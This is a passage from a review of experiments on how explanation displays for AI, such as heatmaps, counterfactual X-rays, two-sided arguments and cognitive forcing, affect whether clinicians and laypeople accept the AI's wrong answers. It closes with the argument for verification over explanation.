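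In interviews by Wysocki and colleagues, explanations increased clinicians' trust in the AI when its output matched expert opinion. When the case was complex and the AI was wrong, experienced clinicians trusted it less after seeing the explanations, while less experienced ones gave mixed answers. Averaging trust over all cases would have counted the experienced clinicians' justified doubts against the explanations.

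## Experiments with redesigned tools

Adding detail to a display doesn't reliably help users reject an AI's wrong answers while keeping its right ones. In an experiment reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately with maps of the tumour's location than with the simplest version of the AI, and they found the fuller display harder to understand. Other researchers have changed what users can control, what they compare, or when they see the AI's answer. They tested most of these changes on laypeople, often with explanations other than heatmaps.

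### Controls for exploring one picture

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people explanations of how a model identifies birds. The participants all had academic or research affiliations, but their knowledge of birds and machine learning varied. They saw heatmaps, bar charts of concepts such as "wings", and prototypes, which are image regions from the training data that the model treats as typical. Each kind of explanation came in a fixed version and three interactive ones:

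- With filtering, a slider hid the less important parts of the explanation.
- With overlays, pointing at the heatmap brought up the name of the nearest body part, and pointing at a concept marked its place on the bird.
- With editing, six menus changed features such as the colour of the wing, and the prediction and explanation updated.

Participants tried each of the 12 combinations for about two minutes. Half said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming, and 18 liked the overlays and preferred them to both the fixed versions and editing. Twenty found editing useful for understanding how the model reasoned in general, but 12 found it overwhelming. Six menus with two options each produce 64 possible pictures, and 11 participants struggled to tell which change had caused which effect. In 61 of the 72 editing trials, participants changed one feature at a time and undid each change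 before trying the next.

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that tools should allow only one edit at a time. This would make cause and effect clearer, but it would also hide some faults. If a model recognises a bird by either a red wing or a red head, changing one of them leaves the prediction the same, and the user may wrongly conclude that the model ignores colour. The user has to change both to discover the rule.

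Participants' ratings of their own understanding of the model did not differ significantly between the versions. The explanations were mock-ups made by the researchers, so there was no faulty model to detect. The researchers warn that editing could encourage confirmation bias, because users might keep changing the explanation until it matches what they already believe. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, interactive programs did not make practitioners more accurate than fixed charts. So far, the evidence shows that people like some interactive controls, but not that the controls improve their understanding or accuracy.

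### Arguments for and against an answer

A heatmap usually supports the answer the AI has given. A tool could also present the case against that answer, so that the user can weigh both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using a language model's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates who knew basic mathematics, physics and chemistry but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

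The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or a list of the answer's merits and flaws. A second language model wrote the argument and the list after the first model had answered.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements overall |
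|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Merits and flaws | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

The one-sided argument persuaded people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Listing merits and flaws made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This reduced what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, from 47.3% when people saw only the answer to 40.9%.

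Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided display helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and people who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements. The drop in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% is weak evidence, because with about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, two displays could differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance.

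The benefit also depended on how well people knew the problem. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem.

| Participant's knowledge | Correct, answer only | Correct, merits and flaws | False trust, answer only | False trust, merits and flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the solution | 80.0% | 61.5% | 29.2% | 28.6% |
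| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 64.0% | 51.0% | 35.7% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 56.7% | 54.3% | 45.9% |

People who said they knew the solution did better with the bare answer. They could compare it with their own, and a plausible list of flaws may have made them doubt a correct answer. The list helped most when people thought they might solve the problem with more time. Those who could not solve it did better with the list than with the bare answer, and slightly better again with the full reasoning (58.9% correct and 43.9% false trust). These differences are even less certain because the subgroups are smaller.

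*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar display, comparing an AI that gives a single verdict with one that presents competing explanations and leaves the judgement to the doctor. According to Ud Din and colleagues, ten clinicians took part. Accuracy improved significantly for experienced users on complex cases, while less experienced users benefited less, possibly because weighing two arguments took too much mental effort.

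The redesigned tools may help people who know enough to weigh the arguments but are still unsure of the answer. Both an experienced doctor facing a complex case and a high school graduate who might solve a problem with more time fit this description. This would explain the results of both experiments, which seem to disagree about who benefits. However, the clinical finding comes from part of a ten-person sample, and its p-value of 0.045 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The clinicians' confidence also rose, which is useful only if it rose mainly when they were right.

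### Comparing an image with an altered copy

*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps of X-rays with counterfactual images, which are copies altered to change a model's answer. The model classified lungs as healthy or as having pneumonia, which appears as cloudiness. A heatmap can mark the same part of a lung whether or not the model detected cloudiness there.

To make the altered images, they adapted a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate images from one class to another and back. A penalty for failing to restore the original after a round trip discourages the networks from changing the rest of the image. But an ordinary CycleGAN learns how the two classes differ in the training data, which may not be what the classifier uses. Mertes and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the classifier's response. For a healthy X-ray $x$ and its altered copy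 $G(x)$, the penalty is

$$\left\| C(G(x)) - \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \right\|^2$$

where $C$ gives the classifier's probabilities for "healthy" and "pneumonia", in that order. If the classifier still considers the altered copy 70% likely to be healthy, the penalty is $0.7^2 + (0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.98$. If it considers the copy 90% likely to show pneumonia, the penalty falls to 0.02. A similar penalty applies in the other direction. With the added penalty, the altered copies changed the classifier's answer 95% of the time, compared with 38% for an ordinary CycleGAN.

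The researchers then recruited 122 people through an online work platform and randomly assigned them to see counterfactual images, LIME heatmaps or LRP heatmaps. They excluded four who never looked at the explanations or did not take the task seriously. Of the remaining 118, only eight had experience in health care. Each participant saw 12 X-rays, half of which the AI had classified wrongly, and used a slider to blend the original into the counterfactual image or the heatmap. They had to predict the AI's answer rather than diagnose the X-ray themselves.

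People who saw counterfactual images predicted the AI's answers better than those who saw heatmaps, by about 1.5 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the counterfactual group did better than about 93% of those who saw heatmaps. People in the counterfactual group also described the AI's reasoning more accurately. They more often mentioned cloudiness, while many people in the heatmap groups thought the AI relied on organs or areas around the lungs.

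The prediction task strongly favoured the counterfactual images because the direction of the change reveals the AI's answer. If the lungs become clearer as the user moves the slider, the AI must have classified the original as showing pneumonia. The heatmaps gave no equivalent clue because the researchers had hidden the negative attributions, which had confused people in a pilot study. The participants' better descriptions are stronger evidence that they learned which property mattered, but neither result shows that they could tell when the AI was wrong.

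The LIME group trusted the AI about as much as the counterfactual group did, although it was much worse at predicting the AI's answers. Mertes and colleagues note that the LIME group's trust may not have been justified. They designed the alterations to be obvious to laypeople and suspect that experts would find them exaggerated. A version for radiologists would need smaller changes, which they had not yet tested properly.

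Two radiologists tested a different kind of counterfactual image in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023). They rated their confidence in 240 AI predictions on a five-point scale, once with ordinary attribution methods and once with an animation that turned the X-ray into its altered copy, shown with a heatmap of the changes. Compared with the ordinary methods, the animation and heatmap raised the radiologists' confidence by 0.15 points when the AI had correctly detected a finding and by 0.04 points when the detection was a false positive.

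Only the first increase was statistically significant, but judging by the reported p-values and spreads, the gap between the two increases could easily be due to chance. The results therefore don't show that the animation helped radiologists separate correct detections from false alarms. An increase of 0.15 on a five-point scale is also very small, and two readers can't represent radiologists in general.

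### Showing similar cases instead of advice

*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that builds on doctors' habit of comparing a patient with others they have seen. The tool offers an explanation for each possible outcome, using examples of similar cases, instead of recommending one diagnosis and justifying it. For a possible fracture, such a tool might show one similar X-ray with a fracture and one without, and the doctor would have to decide which is more like the patient's.

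Ud Din and colleagues report that 16 clinicians tested the method and their diagnostic accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with specialists benefiting most. They suggest that the method works by making clinicians actively compare alternatives. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures how the clinicians reached their decisions.

The choice of examples could also introduce an error that is hard to notice. If the software matches X-rays because they carry the same hospital tag, it may retrieve several tagged cases with the same disease. The images would all be genuine, and a radiologist might take the shared diagnosis as medical evidence. To prevent this, the tool would have to show why it matched the cases, which could require another attribution.

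### Making users think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement so that people think more carefully. In medicine, it includes checklists, planned pauses, and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* because they suspected that users seldom study each explanation and instead form a general opinion of how competent the AI is.

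The analysis covered 199 online workers in the United States, each of whom saw two of the displays. For each pictured meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanations were numbers for carbohydrates and flavour rather than heatmaps.

Two of the displays showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three others used cognitive forcing. Depending on the display, users had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before they saw the suggestion. A final condition had no AI. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to replace.

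| Condition | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. People with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly.

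Cognitive forcing must also have made people less accurate, by about 5 percentage points, on the meals where the AI was right. It raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which alone should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. Relying less on the AI is worthwhile only if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than ignoring a right one, as it might when the suggestion is to send a patient home.

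Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. Users found cognitive forcing significantly more complex, but their average preference was only slightly lower (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and not significantly so. The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies cognitive forcing to writing with AI, also warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and harm performance.

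The researchers also checked whether cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy difficult thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with cognitive forcing, up from 2% without it. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, regardless of the replacement they chose (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so whether the benefit was unequal depends on the measure.

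The experiment doesn't show that people studied the explanations more carefully. Every form of cognitive forcing included an explanation, and participants might have resisted wrong suggestions just as well without one. Some may never have clicked the button to see the suggestion. A condition with forcing but no explanation would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

Tests with experts leave more questions unanswered. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* describes an experiment in which nine radiologists first rated breast ultrasound images without the AI. They then saw the AI's estimate of the cancer risk together with matching typical images, and could revise their ratings. Because the estimate and the typical images appeared together, we can't tell which of the two changed a radiologist's mind. The eight sleep scorers in the experiment by Kraft and colleagues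 missed fewer arousals when they used the AI to check their scoring afterwards, but they also accepted many false alarms.

Making an initial judgement doesn't guarantee that the final one will be independent of the AI either. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, everyone chose before seeing the AI's answer, and many still switched from a right choice to a wrong one. The pathologists' false confirmation suggests that committing first may even strengthen a mistake the user and the AI share.

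### Medical concepts in prostate scans

Radiologists describe a prostate lesion by features such as its shape and how dark it is, and a tool can explain its answer in the same terms. Ud Din and colleagues compare three experiments on prostate MRI to argue that the kind of explanation matters. In two, with ten radiologists each, heatmaps were rated poorly and did not help radiologists detect lesions. In the third, by Hamm and colleagues (2023), seven radiologists used an interactive tool based on concepts, and their understanding, trust and accuracy in scoring lesions improved.

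*Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* reports what appears to be the same interactive tool. The model had an AUC of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and less experienced readers needed 58 seconds less per scan. However, they could have been faster because they checked the scans less thoroughly. To rule that out, researchers would need to measure readers' accuracy separately on scans where the model was wrong.

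The contrast between the experiments is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of using concepts. The experiments used different models, and a better model might have fixed the misplaced marks that made radiologists dislike the heatmaps. The successful tool was also interactive, and Ud Din and colleagues list Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, among its methods, so it may have combined concepts with heatmaps. A fair test would give the same radiologists the same model's answers with each kind of explanation.

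Concepts can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In another experiment in the review, six clinicians saw scores for medical attributes and typical examples from the training data. Their confidence rose whether the AI was right or wrong. A doctor may find "irregular margin" easier to accept than a red patch, even if the model is wrong about the margin.

### Explaining why the model is unsure

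A tool can also warn users when the model is likely to be wrong. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, developed a score that both measures uncertainty and shows where it comes from. Their software tries to rebuild the input from the model's internal features. Where it fails, the input probably differs from the training data, and the prediction is less reliable. The score is

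$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j w_j \, |x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

where $x_j$ is a part of the input, $\hat{x}_j$ is its rebuilt version, and $w_j$ is its share of the total attribution. Suppose a picture of a blood cell has only two parts. The nucleus has an error of 0.4 and a weight of 0.8, and the background has an error of 0.6 and a weight of 0.2. The nucleus then contributes 0.32 to the uncertainty and the background only 0.12, although the software rebuilt the background less accurately. A heatmap of these contributions would direct an expert to the nucleus.

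Five medical experts examined nine predictions about blood cells. Three were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts first saw each prediction and its score, and they agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses (40%).

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance. But half of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who trusted the scores would have had good reason to accept them. The study also had no group without scores, so the scores might have reduced the experts' agreement from a higher level. Even if the 30 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 23% to 59%.

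After seeing the uncertainty heatmap, the experts tended to become more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. When a wrong prediction had low uncertainty, the effect was mixed. In four responses, an expert became more confident in a wrong prediction because the heatmap marked the same things that had made the expert unsure. These experts seemed to feel that the tool understood their doubts, so they trusted its answer more. The explanation therefore helped least with errors the model makes confidently, which are the most dangerous.

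### Which improvements have more than one study behind them

The evidence is strongest for delaying the AI's suggestion or asking users to decide first. Besides their own experiment, Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier studies in which each of these changes improved decisions. But in their experiment laypeople made decisions about simple meals, and the size of the effect on doctors is unknown.

Two experiments favour presenting both sides, one with 50 high school graduates across the two relevant groups and one with ten clinicians. They differ in their tasks and in who benefited, so they support the general idea better than any particular design. Two studies also support counterfactual images, but one measured laypeople's predictions of the AI's answers and the other measured the confidence of two radiologists, so they don't establish that such images help anyone reject a wrong diagnosis.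 The results for similar cases, prostate concepts and explained uncertainty each come from one small group of experts.

None of these experiments tested whether the new design exposed a deliberately planted shortcut, such as a model's reliance on a hospital tag. A radiologist may reject a model's wrong diagnosis because they know the right one, without discovering why the model failed. Asking users to decide first could therefore protect individual patients but leave the fault in the model.

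### The case for abandoning explanations

Some researchers consider these improvements a distraction. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that explaining a complex model after the fact is a contradictory goal. If an explanation captured exactly how the model works, people could understand the model and would not need a separate explanation. An explanation that captures less is either unfaithful or faithful to an unknown degree. Users may trust it because it makes sense to them, even though they learn little about the model from it.

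One proposal is to put more effort into verification, in which experts test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. A hospital could then rely on a model that had performed well under agreed conditions, just as people rely on many things they don't understand. Researchers would also study the model's internal workings, as long as they didn't present the results as explanations of the world.

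The experiments with clinicians partly support this argument, since a heatmap usually added little to the AI's answer. In the COVID-19 case, too, the first warning came from testing the networks on X-rays from another region. But the test showed only that performance fell, and DeGrave and colleagues needed heatmaps and edited X-rays to find out why.

This points to the best reply to Afroogh and colleagues, which is that verification depends on someone thinking of the right test, and an imperfect explanation can suggest one. The horse classifier's high score on horses gave researchers no reason to test it on cars with a copyright tag, but the heatmap did. The heatmap didn't have to capture the whole model to suggest an experiment whose result they could check.

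Afroogh and colleagues partly accept this point. They call explanation tools useful for debugging and mainly criticize explanations meant to earn users' trust. The reply therefore supports the use of heatmaps by an engineer who can alter the input and rerun the model, but it gives much less support for their use by a doctor who has only the heatmap and a few minutes to decide.
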